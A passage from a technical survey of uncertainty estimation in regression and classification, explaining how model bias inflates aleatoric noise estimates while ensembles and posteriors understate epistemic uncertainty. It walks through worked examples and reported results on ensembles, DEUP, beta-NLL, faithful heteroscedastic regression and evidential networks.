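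The relation describes the expected loss on fresh outcomes. A network that has memorised its training labels has small residuals on them, so it can underestimate the noise instead. But if the variance fits fresh data, any error in the mean increases the noise estimate.

*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) derives the same relation and proposes a remedy, which estimates the noise in the training labels as extra unknowns on the assumption that it averages to zero. The paper concedes that the resulting estimator is still biased, though less so than the alternatives. Jiménez and colleagues examine other changes to training, such as a warm-up period before the variance is learned. These can make the mean more accurate, which shrinks the second term, but they leave the relation itself unchanged. (Variance heads also cause gradient problems during training, which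 can add to the error in the mean.)

A similar relation holds for classifiers. Among inputs that get the same prediction from a calibrated classifier, the predicted entropy equals the average true entropy plus the average divergence of the true distributions from the prediction. The X-ray model that assigned 50% to every scan is an extreme case. If it were a single network, all of its predicted entropy would count as noise, even if every scan were unambiguous.

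### A straight line through a slight curve

An invented example, which comes from no paper, shows that high accuracy does not prevent this. Suppose that

$$y = 10x + x^2 + \varepsilon,$$

where x is uniform between −1 and 1 and the noise ε has a variance of 0.01. An analyst fits a straight line and assumes that the noise variance is the same everywhere. Since x² averages 1/3 over this range and is uncorrelated with x, the best line is 10x + 1/3. It misses the true curve by x² − 1/3, which is −1/3 in the middle of the range and 2/3 at either end.

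The outcome has a total variance of 33.43, and the line explains 33.33 of it, so R² (the share of variance explained) is about 0.997, which most analysts would consider a very good fit. But the average squared miss is 4/45, or about 0.089, so the estimated noise variance is 0.01 + 0.089 = 0.099, about ten times the true value of 0.01.

Checking the prediction intervals would not help much either. The line's nominal 95% interval extends 0.62 on each side of the prediction and contains about 96% of all outcomes, but only about 31% of those at x = 1. As with the calibrated classifier in the first section, errors in different places cancel in the average.

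The high R² mostly reflects the steep slope. If the curve were x + x² instead of 10x + x², R² would fall to 0.77, but the noise estimate and the line's errors would be the same. Log loss is more informative, because adding an x² term to the model lowers the expected log loss by 1.15 nats but raises R² only from 0.9970 to 0.9997. However, the analyst learns of this improvement only by trying the better model, since the line's log loss alone doesn't indicate how much of that loss comes from noise.

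The epistemic estimate is wrong in the opposite direction. For a line fitted to n points, the usual formula gives the fitted value at x a variance of about 0.099 × (1 + 3x²)/n.

| Training points | Estimated noise variance | Estimated epistemic variance at x = 1 | Squared error of the best line at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.0004 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.00004 | 0.44 |

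At x = 1, the actual squared error is about 110 times the epistemic estimate with 100 points and about 11,000 times the estimate with 10,000 points.

A more flexible noise estimate makes the split at x = 1 worse. Suppose the analyst keeps the line but adds a variance head that can give a different variance at each x. By the relation above, the variance head will estimate the noise variance as 0.454 at x = 1, which is 45 times the true value, and as 0.121 at x = 0. Its estimate will be correct only where the line crosses the curve, near x = ±0.58. At x = 1, the total of 0.454 is now a correct forecast of the squared prediction error, but almost all of it is labelled aleatoric. That label implies that a better model would not help, although adding one term to the model would remove 98% of the total.

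### Why more data makes the split worse

A Bayesian posterior depends on how well each candidate model explains the data compared with the other candidates. In the example, a line that runs 0.05 above the best one has a slightly larger squared error, which lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.013 nats per data point. After 100 points, the best line's likelihood is about 3.5 times that of the higher line. After 10,000 points, it is more than 10⁵⁴ times as large. Almost all the posterior probability therefore ends up very close to the best line. The curve fits the data far better, but it has no effect on the posterior because it is not among the candidates.

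Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove a general version of this for smooth models with finitely many parameters. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the model in the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and the curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The width does not reflect how large that smallest divergence is. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), they show that the posterior concentrates in a similar way for much more flexible models, including nonparametric regression, when the true distribution lies outside what the prior allows.

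The same concentration is desirable when the class contains the truth. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) illustrate this in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* with yes-or-no observations whose true probability is 0.35. The posterior is broad after one observation and a narrow peak at 0.35 after 10,000. An analyst who looks only at the posterior can't tell this case from the straight line, because both end in a narrow peak.

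Misspecification can also make the posterior too narrow or too wide to represent the uncertainty about which model in the class is best. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the example of a statistician who estimates a mean and wrongly assumes that the observations have variance 1. The posterior is centred correctly, but its 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96/√n whatever the true variance is. If the true variance is 9, the interval is a third as wide as it should be and contains the true mean in only about 49% of repeated samples. If the true variance is 0.25, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and contains the true mean in more than 99.9% of them. Collecting more data doesn't bring either percentage closer to 95%.

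For the straight line, this second problem is minor. Across many samples of 10,000 points, the fitted value at x = 1 would have a variance of about 0.000055, compared with the 0.00004 that the formula gives. The line's squared distance from the curve is 0.44, so correcting the width would barely affect the answer.

### Noise, bias and variance

Jiménez and colleagues generalise the argument with the bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics. They imagine repeating the whole of training many times, each time with a new training sample D and a new setting γ of everything random in the procedure, such as the initial weights. If ŷ is the prediction that results, its expected squared error on a fresh outcome at x is

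$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y})^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \mathrm{bias}^2(x) + \mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

The bias is the gap between the average prediction over all these repetitions and the true mean. The variance is how much individual predictions scatter around their own average, and it has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat{y}\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat{y}\mid x, D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat{y}\mid x, D]\big).$$

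The first term is procedural uncertainty, and the second is data uncertainty, the scatter that comes from drawing a different sample.

In this framework, bias and variance are both epistemic, since a better model or more data could reduce them. But an ensemble or a posterior estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among predictions, and bias causes none because it recurs in every repetition. The epistemic estimate therefore omits bias, and by the relation derived above, the aleatoric estimate includes it.

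The straight line is again an extreme case. At x = 1 with 10,000 points, the noise is 0.01, the squared bias is 0.44 and the variance is about 0.00006. Least squares has a single solution, so ten lines fitted to the same sample from ten random starts would be identical, and an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on them would be exactly zero.

Large neural networks are far more flexible than straight-line models, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that flexibility removes bias only in the limit of unlimited data. With a finite sample, a network must favour some functions over others to learn anything. Practitioners strengthen that preference through regularisation, which reduces variance but increases bias. Weight penalties shrink the parameters, and early stopping and dropout also limit how closely the network can fit accidents of the sample.

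Regularisation can improve a prediction while making the epistemic estimate less complete. Suppose the true mean at some input is 1, the noise variance is 2, and there are ten observations. Their average has no bias and a variance of 0.2, so its expected squared error is 0.2. Shrinking the average by 20% towards zero, the simplest form of regularisation, lowers its variance to 0.128 and raises its squared bias to 0.04, for an expected squared error of 0.168. This reduction in error is why people regularise. But the variance, which serves as the epistemic estimate, now accounts for only 76% of the expected squared error, whereas before it accounted for all of it.

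Bayesian methods have this problem too, because a prior on the weights acts as a regulariser. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, add that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, also regularises in ways that are not fully understood, and that finite computing time restricts which weights training can reach. Even if the model class contains the true function, the prior, optimiser and limited computing time together may systematically keep the trained model away from it. Lahlou and colleagues expect this to be worst when data are scarce.

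A more philosophical objection is that the noise estimate isn't wrong. Haußmann and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that neither more data nor better optimisation can reduce, given the model class. By that definition, 0.099 is the right aleatoric uncertainty if the model class is limited to straight lines. Similarly, a model that tracked every detail of a die throw could predict the result, and we call the roll random only relative to models that don't.

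But the same paper also classifies misspecification as epistemic uncertainty, of a systematic kind that persists even with infinite data and perfectly stable training. The 0.089 caused by the curve fits both descriptions. The choice of label matters less than what a user needs to know. Someone who takes "aleatoric" to mean "a better model would not help" will draw the wrong conclusion from 0.099, and the clinic relies on that reading when it decides to take another photograph.

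### A test with deep ensembles

To see how much bias distorts the estimates of real networks, Jiménez and colleagues built an artificial problem with a known answer. The outcomes follow

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4,$$

with x drawn from a distribution that favours values near 1. On the right, the curve is smooth, the noise is strong and data are plentiful. On the left, the curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise. It completes about seven cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.2, and only about 7% of the points fall there, so a sample of 500 has roughly 36 points with which to trace seven waves.

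They compared a deep ensemble of ten networks with a "reference distribution", the distribution of predictions that would result from repeating training with fresh data and fresh random starts. They approximated it by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each, for 200 networks in total. Its variance gives the combined data and procedural uncertainty but does not include bias, which they could measure separately because they knew the true function.

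On the left, the ensemble's average prediction missed the oscillations, and its noise estimate was far too high. A prediction that ran flat through the waves would, by the relation derived above, have a noise estimate of about 0.5, the mean square of a sine wave. The true noise variance at x = 0.1 is 0.0001. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was too low, and it kept falling as the sample grew from 50 to 500 points, even where the predictions remained wrong.

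The ensemble also missed part of the variance. Its members all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty. The ensemble's estimates were close to the procedural part of the reference variance and clearly below the total. Jiménez and colleagues ran eight methods. The table below shows averages over the test inputs, with the last two columns for 500 training points.

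| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Bias | Error of the noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
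| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.168 | 0.967 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.115 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.129 | 1.936 |

At 500 points, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance was less than a third of the reference variance. The square of its average bias, 0.010, was two and a half times its epistemic variance, and the average squared bias cannot be lower. The bootstrap ensemble did no better, even though it trains each member on a different resample of the data and should therefore capture some data uncertainty.

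In the table, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo) gave average epistemic uncertainties far above the reference, so not all methods underestimate it. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these high estimates to a failure to learn the function. That may be right, but both methods only approximate the Bayesian posterior, so the result is weak evidence about what exact Bayesian inference would give. Neither method estimated the noise better than the ensemble did.

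The deep ensemble's average error in estimating the noise fell from 0.235 with 100 points to 0.122 with 500. The improvement came on the right, where the curve is easy to learn, while the noise estimate on the left remained too high.

The researchers repeated the test on real data, using records of New York taxi trips from 2016 to predict a trip's duration from 14 features. As a substitute for fresh samples, they split the 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000. They trained five networks on each subset, which gave a reference distribution of 500 networks. They trained the methods under test on only 1% of the data.

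The reference variance averaged 0.0129 (durations were on a logarithmic scale), of which 0.0096 was procedural. The deep ensemble's epistemic estimate averaged 0.0083, or 64% of the average reference variance. The estimate was below the reference variance for about 80% of the test trips according to the paper's text, although a figure caption implies about 70%. So the finding that ensembles largely miss data uncertainty also holds on a real problem, but the gap is much smaller than on the artificial one.

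The evidence about noise is weaker here. The researchers had no true noise variance to compare against, so they used the average prediction of five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. The ensemble's average noise estimate of 0.1222 differed from this by only 0.0004, though the gap was larger in regions where they estimated the bias to be high. However, a bias shared by the small-data and full-data networks would inflate both estimates and cancel in the comparison. If both had missed the effect of a road closure, for example, both would include that effect in their noise estimates, and the estimates could still agree.

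### Can calibration rescue the epistemic estimate?

The straight line's error would be easy to find with held-out data. A plot of the residuals against x would show them averaging −1/3 in the middle and 2/3 at the ends, a pattern that noise cannot produce. Outcomes can therefore reveal bias that the ensemble's disagreement does not show, and two proposals use them to check or replace the epistemic estimate.

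*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a property called epistemic calibration for two-class problems. A model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group of inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the observed frequency of class 1 equals the average prediction. Inputs in a group must share the full set of member predictions, not only the same average. Jiménez and colleagues argue that bias makes epistemic uncertainty impossible to estimate fully. Hoarau answers that second-order models can still be trusted locally, in the groups where the calibration condition holds, and that one can test for it.

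Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble's average predicted probability of class 1 is 0.7 on each of two equally large groups of inputs, and its members agree on the first group but disagree on the second. If class 1 occurs 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, its overall frequency is 70%, so ordinary calibration holds. Epistemic calibration rightly fails, because the amount of disagreement contains information about the outcome that the average does not use.

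Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. If r is the observed frequency in a group and φ is a randomly chosen member's prediction, the average of (r − φ)² must equal the variance that the model reports as its epistemic uncertainty. This appears to test the size of the epistemic estimate. But for any r,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\varphi)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\varphi) + \big(r - \mathbb{E}[\varphi]\big)^2,$$

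so the two sides agree whenever the average prediction equals r, however large or small the variance is. The coin agents from the previous section show the consequence. If the coin has a bias of 2/3, the fixed-bias agent and the all-or-nothing agent both pass, though one reports an epistemic variance of 0 and the other 2/9. Pairs of tosses would tell them apart, as in the method of Johnson and colleagues, but epistemic calibration uses one outcome per input.

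The property provides a useful but narrower guarantee. Hoarau proves that if it holds, the spread of the member predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond their average, so the spread cannot signal the model's bias. He presents this as an impossibility theorem. He also notes that his guarantee concerns averages over inputs with the same reported distribution, whereas the bias in Jiménez and colleagues' account is the distance from the true probability at each input. He therefore regards the two results as complementary. An ensemble could have this property while reporting the same distribution for easy and ambiguous photographs, and its errors within that group would then appear as noise, as in the X-ray example.

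His experiments are consistent with the role of misspecification. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated on two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, where such a boundary suits the data. On a version of CIFAR-10 that asks whether an image belongs to one class or not, it beat only random forests among the methods with a genuine second-order distribution. Two dropout-style methods did well. The test also becomes hard to apply to large ensembles, because the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of members, leaving most groups empty.

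### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues instead define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, also called regret, in their method Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP). For squared error, excess risk equals (f − m)², so it includes bias by definition.

DEUP trains a second model, the error predictor, on losses that the main model incurred on examples it had not trained on. It then subtracts an estimate of the noise:

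$$\text{epistemic estimate}(x) = \text{predicted loss}(x) - \text{estimated noise}(x).$$

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a Gaussian process fitted to points at both ends of an interval, with a gap in the middle. The model's estimated uncertainty in the gap was so small that its band did not contain the true function. Adding five points did not fix this, and the updated model's estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere. An error predictor that learned how the first model's estimated variance related to its actual squared errors gave more sensible estimates and would have directed further data collection to the gap.

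The method was designed mainly for such interactive settings, in which a system repeatedly chooses new examples to learn from. Each new example can serve as a test case before it joins the training set, so the method needs no separate held-out data. The model's error at a point usually drops once it has trained on that point, so the error predictor takes extra inputs, mainly the model's own variance and an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area around x.

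For the straight line, an ideal error predictor would learn that the expected squared error at x = 1 is 0.454. Subtracting the true noise of 0.01 gives the correct answer, 0.444, which the posterior missed by a factor of 11,000. But the analyst has to supply the 0.01. Subtracting the variance from the line's own variance head instead gives 0.454 − 0.454 = 0. Subtracting the constant estimate of 0.099 gives 0.355 at x = 1 and a negative value where the line crosses the curve. Both noise estimates come from the same biased model, so subtracting them removes some or all of the error that DEUP was meant to find.

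The predicted loss is an upper bound on the excess risk even without a noise estimate, but the bound is more useful when the noise is low. With a noise variance of 0.01, the bounds at x = 1 and at the crossing point are 0.454 and 0.01, so they clearly show where the line is wrong. With a noise variance of 5, they would be 5.44 and 5.00, which would be hard to tell apart in a limited sample. Jiménez and colleagues agree that methods which predict the loss are robust to bias, and say the drawback is the need to train and maintain a second model. That model can also be wrong, particularly where it has few errors to learn from.

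Estimating the noise without relying on a model requires repeated measurements at the same input. If y₁ and y₂ are two such measurements, taken independently, the average of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 is exactly the noise variance, because the true mean cancels in the difference. Two measurements at each of a few hundred inputs would show that the noise variance in the straight-line example is near 0.01, not 0.099. Engineers can often get repeated measurements by running a test twice under the same conditions, but this is impossible for data such as taxi trips, which each happen only once.

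## Studies of training: accurate predictions with wrong variances

A straight line cannot follow a curve, so its noise estimate includes the error from the poor fit. A neural network can follow the curve, but whether it does depends on training, which also sets the noise estimate. Training may stall at a poor fit, which usually lowers accuracy and adds the remaining error to the noise estimate. The network may instead fit every training point exactly and estimate almost no noise. Its accuracy on new data often doesn't suffer, so good accuracy doesn't rule out a noise estimate that is far too low.

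### How a poor fit turns into noise

Both problems come from the Gaussian log loss, which Kendall and Gal used to train variance heads. At each training point, the optimiser moves the predicted mean m and the predicted variance v according to the derivatives of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \frac{m-y}{v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v-(y-m)^2}{2v^2}.$$

For squared error, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean m is proportional to m − y, where y is the observed value. The log loss divides this difference by the predicted variance, so if two points have the same error, the gradient from a point with variance 1 is 100 times smaller than the gradient from a point with variance 0.01.

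This weighting makes sense when the variance is real noise, because a noisy measurement gives less information about the mean. But early in training, a high variance may only mean that the network has not yet fitted that region. Suppose the network misses one point by 1 and another by 0.1, and the variance head has learned to match the squared errors, 1 and 0.01. The pulls are then 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, whereas squared error would have given pulls of 1 and 0.1. The log loss therefore pulls harder on the point that the network already predicts well.

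Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call this a "rich get richer" effect. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise level varies with the input.) They demonstrated it on an easy problem, the sine wave y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. After ten million updates, a network trained with the log loss still missed part of the wave and predicted a wide uncertainty band there. The same kind of network trained with squared error learned the best possible mean in about 100,000 updates.

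The network first learned roughly the best straight line and predicted a variance that matched the residuals. This fit was stable because the errors above and below the line balanced. The network then began to fit the wave from the left. Its predicted variance dropped there, and those points dominated the updates. Seitzer and colleagues express the imbalance as an effective probability of sampling each training point. In the badly fitted region, this probability fell from about 1 in 1,000, the value under uniform sampling, to about 1 in 100,000.

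The failure is optimisation error, not misspecification, because the true mean still minimises the expected log loss and the network was flexible enough to represent it. Changing the optimiser did not help, and no setting brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, although 0.01 was attainable. If the predicted variances match the squared residuals, an error of at least 0.1 means an average noise estimate of at least 0.01, which is 100 times the true noise variance of 0.0001.

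Accuracy did not stay high in this experiment. Anyone who also trained a network with squared error would have noticed the problem, but it is harder to notice from the log-loss network alone, because that network's error levels off as though training had converged.

ObjectSlide is a simulated task in which a network predicts how an object will move after an agent acts on it. A network trained with log loss predicted the easy cases very precisely, but it gave a long tail of hard cases a high variance instead of fitting them well. Seitzer and colleagues found that these hard cases were the non-trivial physical interactions, the most important ones to predict. The network's overall error was also nearly three times that of one trained with squared error (0.0192 against 0.0068).

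### Changing the weights

To reduce the imbalance, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each point's loss by v^β and treat this factor as a constant when they differentiate. They call the result beta-NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. The derivative for the mean becomes

$$\frac{m-y}{v^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the same derivative with respect to the mean as squared error. At β = 0.5, the paper's recommended starting point, the derivative at the point with variance 0.01 is 10 times as large as at the point with variance 1 for the same error, compared with 100 times at β = 0.

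On the sine wave, β = 0.5 gave a good fit across a wide range of network sizes and learning rates. The table below shows some of the other results. Energy, naval and yacht are small standard datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. In the last task, a simulated robot arm moves objects. Higher log-likelihood is better.

| Task | Error, log loss | Error, β = 0.5 | Error, squared-error training | Log-likelihood, log loss | Log-likelihood, β = 0.5 |
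|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −3.22 | −2.41 |
| Naval | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 12.46 | 13.99 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 | −2.86 | −2.47 |
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 |
| Robot arm | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.72 | 24.68 |

The new loss recovered most of the lost accuracy on four of these five tasks, but it increased the error on yacht, which has only 308 examples. Squared-error training was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 UCI datasets, the log loss on five, and β = 0.5 on seven.

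More accurate means did not always come with better variances. When the researchers estimated depth from indoor photographs, setting β to 0.5 lowered the error by less than 2%, from 0.3854 to 0.3789, but the log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the data, became much worse, falling from −4.52 to −7.50.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, eliminated the loss of accuracy caused by predicting variance. They call a network "faithful" if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network without a variance head. Their method multiplies the mean's derivative by the variance, which cancels the division by the variance, and stops the variance head from changing the layers it shares with the mean. Every update to the mean is then identical to an update under squared error, so the final mean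 is the same too. Neither change achieved this alone.

On the naval data, Stirn and colleagues' method had an error of 0.0247, compared with 0.533 for the log loss and 0.159 for beta-NLL with β = 0.5. These errors are on a different scale from those in the table because Stirn and colleagues standardised the outcomes. On the yacht data, their method had an error of 0.0226, compared with 0.657 for the log loss.

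The guarantee covers only the mean, however. On Boston housing prices, the faithful network had the lowest error in the comparison, 0.304, the same as the network without a variance head. Its log-likelihood was −17.4. Keeping the same means but setting the variance to 1 for every house, a value not fitted to the data, raised the log-likelihood to −0.965. The ordinary log-loss network had a larger error, 0.374, but a better log-likelihood than the faithful network, −2.04. A few very overconfident predictions can greatly lower log-likelihood, and the faithful network did have a lower calibration error than the constant variance, but some of its variances must have been far too small.

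These problems carry over to deep ensembles, because averaging the members' variances does not remove the error if they all get stuck at the same solution during training. Stirn and colleagues therefore also applied their changes to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and reported substantial gains.

### Subtracting the model's own error

Even a well-trained variance head estimates noise plus squared error in the mean, as the previous section derived. Stirn and colleagues propose a way to separate them when both clean and noisy versions of the outcomes are available. They train one model on each version and subtract the predicted variances:

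$$\text{noise variance} \approx v_{\text{noisy}}(x) - v_{\text{clean}}(x).$$

They tested this with networks that compress images of handwritten digits and then reconstruct them. The networks predicted substantial variances, mostly along the edges of the digits, even for clean images with no added noise. Those variances reflected detail lost in compression, which a better model could preserve. The researchers then added noise in a rectangular patch, rotated by a different angle for each digit. Subtracting the clean model's variance from the noisy model's left a recognisable picture of the patch. Their networks were as accurate as the mean-only network, whereas ordinary log-loss training raised the error on clean images from 0.759 to 2.27.

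Biologists often have data of this kind because they repeat experiments. Stirn and colleagues applied the method to CRISPR-Cas13, a system that destroys chosen RNA molecules, by training one model on individual measurements and another on their averages. The difference between the two models suggested that more effective guide sequences also have noisier measurements. But an average of three measurements still has a third of the noise variance of a single measurement, so even an ideal subtraction recovers only two thirds of that variance.

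### When the residuals vanish

Large networks often have enough parameters to pass through every training point, including its noise. The variance head then has no errors from which to learn. If v equals the squared residual r², the loss at that point is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log r^2.$$

This loss is −1.80 for a residual of 0.1 and −6.41 for a residual of 0.001, and it falls without limit as the residual approaches zero. The training loss therefore has no minimum. A closer fit with a smaller variance always lowers it, even when the outcomes are very noisy.

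Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied how penalties on the weights affect this. They train one network with weights θ for the mean and another with weights φ for the precision, which is one divided by the variance. Their objective is

$$\rho\,L(\theta,\phi) + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma\|\theta\|^2 + (1-\gamma)\|\phi\|^2\big],$$

where L is the log loss, ρ sets the importance of fitting the data, and γ divides the penalty between the two networks.

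When ρ is near 0, both networks output constants regardless of the data. When ρ is near 1, the mean passes through the training points and the noise estimate vanishes. With a strong penalty on the mean and a weak one on the precision, the mean stays flat and the variance matches each residual. This looks like the failure on the sine wave, but here the penalties cause it, so longer training would not help. A good fit requires settings between these extremes, where both functions adapt to the data without overfitting.

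The researchers varied ρ and γ on simulated data and four UCI datasets, and found that a small change could abruptly switch the network from one behaviour to another. To check that this didn't depend on the architecture, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised steep slopes instead of large weights. The equations for this simplified problem have no solution when the penalties are zero, and numerical solutions showed a pattern similar to the real networks'. The theory doesn't predict where the boundaries between behaviours are, so practitioners still have to search for good settings.

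Wong-Toi and colleagues suggest searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which crosses the region of good fits. With 20 candidate values for each setting, this takes 20 training runs instead of 400. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the resulting network had a mean squared test error of 0.11, while beta-NLL averaged 14.99 over six runs. On a power plant dataset, the two methods performed about equally. Beta-NLL's error on the concrete data had a standard deviation of 28.75 across runs. Seitzer and colleagues saw no such instability on the same dataset, so much of the gap may come from differences in how the two groups trained their networks.

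Test accuracy also became erratic near ρ = 1 in Wong-Toi and colleagues' experiments, so checking the predicted mean on held-out data would often have revealed a problem. That check is less useful for the larger networks in common use, which can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well.

### Estimating the variance after training

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, provide the clearest evidence that accurate networks can have badly wrong variances. They used the accuracy of the predicted mean on held-out data to decide when to stop training, then compared the variances that different losses had produced. One task was to estimate people's ages from photographs. The table also shows the log loss after they multiplied all of a network's variances by a single constant, chosen using 2,410 held-out photographs. Lower is better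 in every column.

| Method | Average error in years | Log loss as trained | Log loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 4.88 | | 3.43 |
| Log loss | 4.86 | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| Log loss in another parameterisation | 4.90 | 54.9 | 3.41 |
| Beta-NLL | 4.87 | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| Faithful | 4.88 | 104 | 3.60 |
| Variance fitted after training | 4.88 | | 3.25 |

The prediction errors, in years, are nearly identical, but the log loss as trained ranges from 12 to 104. A variance 100 times too small adds about 47 nats to the expected log loss, so these losses reflect severe overconfidence. The faithful network preserved the accuracy of its mean, as its proof guarantees, but had the worst variances.

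The results were more extreme for QM9, a collection of small molecules with ten chemical properties to predict. For one property, the average errors of all methods were between 25.3 and 26.7, but the log loss of the ordinary variance network was 281 before rescaling and −1.94 afterwards. (Log loss can be negative for numerical outcomes because a probability density can exceed 1.) The networks had often ranked the molecules correctly by uncertainty but got the overall scale of the uncertainty wrong.

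A collapsed scale also distorts the split between the two kinds of uncertainty. In the earlier example of two networks that predict a patient's length of stay, the average predicted variance was 5 and the variance of the means was 4, so 44% of the total was epistemic. If both networks predicted variances 100 times smaller, the epistemic share would be 99%. The predicted means would not change, so neither would the squared error. A hospital might then collect more data to reduce uncertainty that is mostly noise.

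To avoid the collapse, Jordahn and colleagues train a network only to predict the mean and then freeze it. They fit the variance on data the network has not seen, where the residuals have not vanished. Nix and Weigend proposed a similar step for small networks in 1994. Jordahn and colleagues also attach a separate linear variance head to each internal layer and average the resulting bell curves, which all share the same mean.

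The internal layers matter because the last layer may have discarded information about the noise. Suppose the mean depends only on one feature and the noise only on another. Training a network to predict the mean does not reward keeping the second feature. The faithful method can have the same problem, because it prevents the variance head from shaping the shared layers. In most of Jordahn and colleagues' tests, heads on intermediate layers did better than a head on the last layer, and the average of all heads usually did best.

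On one QM9 property, 200 held-out molecules were enough for this method to outperform the rescaled alternatives, whereas training used 110,000. The researchers also applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two large chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, which would take too much compute to retrain with a variance head. Using the method with 10,000 held-out molecules, instead of a constant variance, lowered the log loss from 0.290 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.354 to −1.94 for AllScAIP, without changing the mean predictions.

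The method did worse than beta-NLL on California house prices, with a log loss of 0.519 against 0.434. The networks for that dataset had not collapsed in the first place, probably because training stopped before they could fit every point.

Jordahn and colleagues did not see the optimisation failure described by Seitzer and colleagues. They suggest that earlier studies may have used the log loss on held-out data to decide when to stop training, which can end it before the mean is accurate. This may explain some earlier results, but it cannot explain the sine wave, where ten million updates weren't enough. It seems more likely that networks can get stuck, but that large networks on standard tasks often don't.

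A variance fitted on new data predicts the total squared error well, but not necessarily the noise. The large chemistry models predict energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate quantum method. Repeating such a calculation gives essentially the same number, so the energies contain almost no noise. Nearly all of the fitted variance must therefore be model error, which a better model could reduce. Jordahn and colleagues present their method as estimating aleatoric uncertainty, although they also note that a variance head's estimate includes all of the residual error. A chemist could safely use this variance to decide which predictions to distrust, but not whether a better model would help.

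### Evidential networks

Evidential networks estimate epistemic uncertainty too, but they learn their second-order distribution from the same single labels. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, developed the best-known version for numerical outcomes. For each input, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over possible means and variances (this β has nothing to do with the one in beta-NLL). The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainty estimates are

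$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by ν, which Amini and colleagues interpret as a number of "virtual observations". The formula resembles the variance of an average, which is the noise variance divided by the number of observations. The interpretation would be sound if ν tracked the amount of relevant training data.

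The training loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log \mathrm{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The first part is the log loss of the predictive distribution, a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. The second is a regulariser, with strength λ, that penalises high evidence when the prediction is wrong.

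The first part cannot determine ν, because the t-distribution depends on three quantities and the network outputs four. β and ν can therefore change together without affecting the prediction. The rows below all have α = 3 and the same γ, and give exactly the same t-distribution.

| ν | β | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Total | Penalty per unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 21 |
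| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
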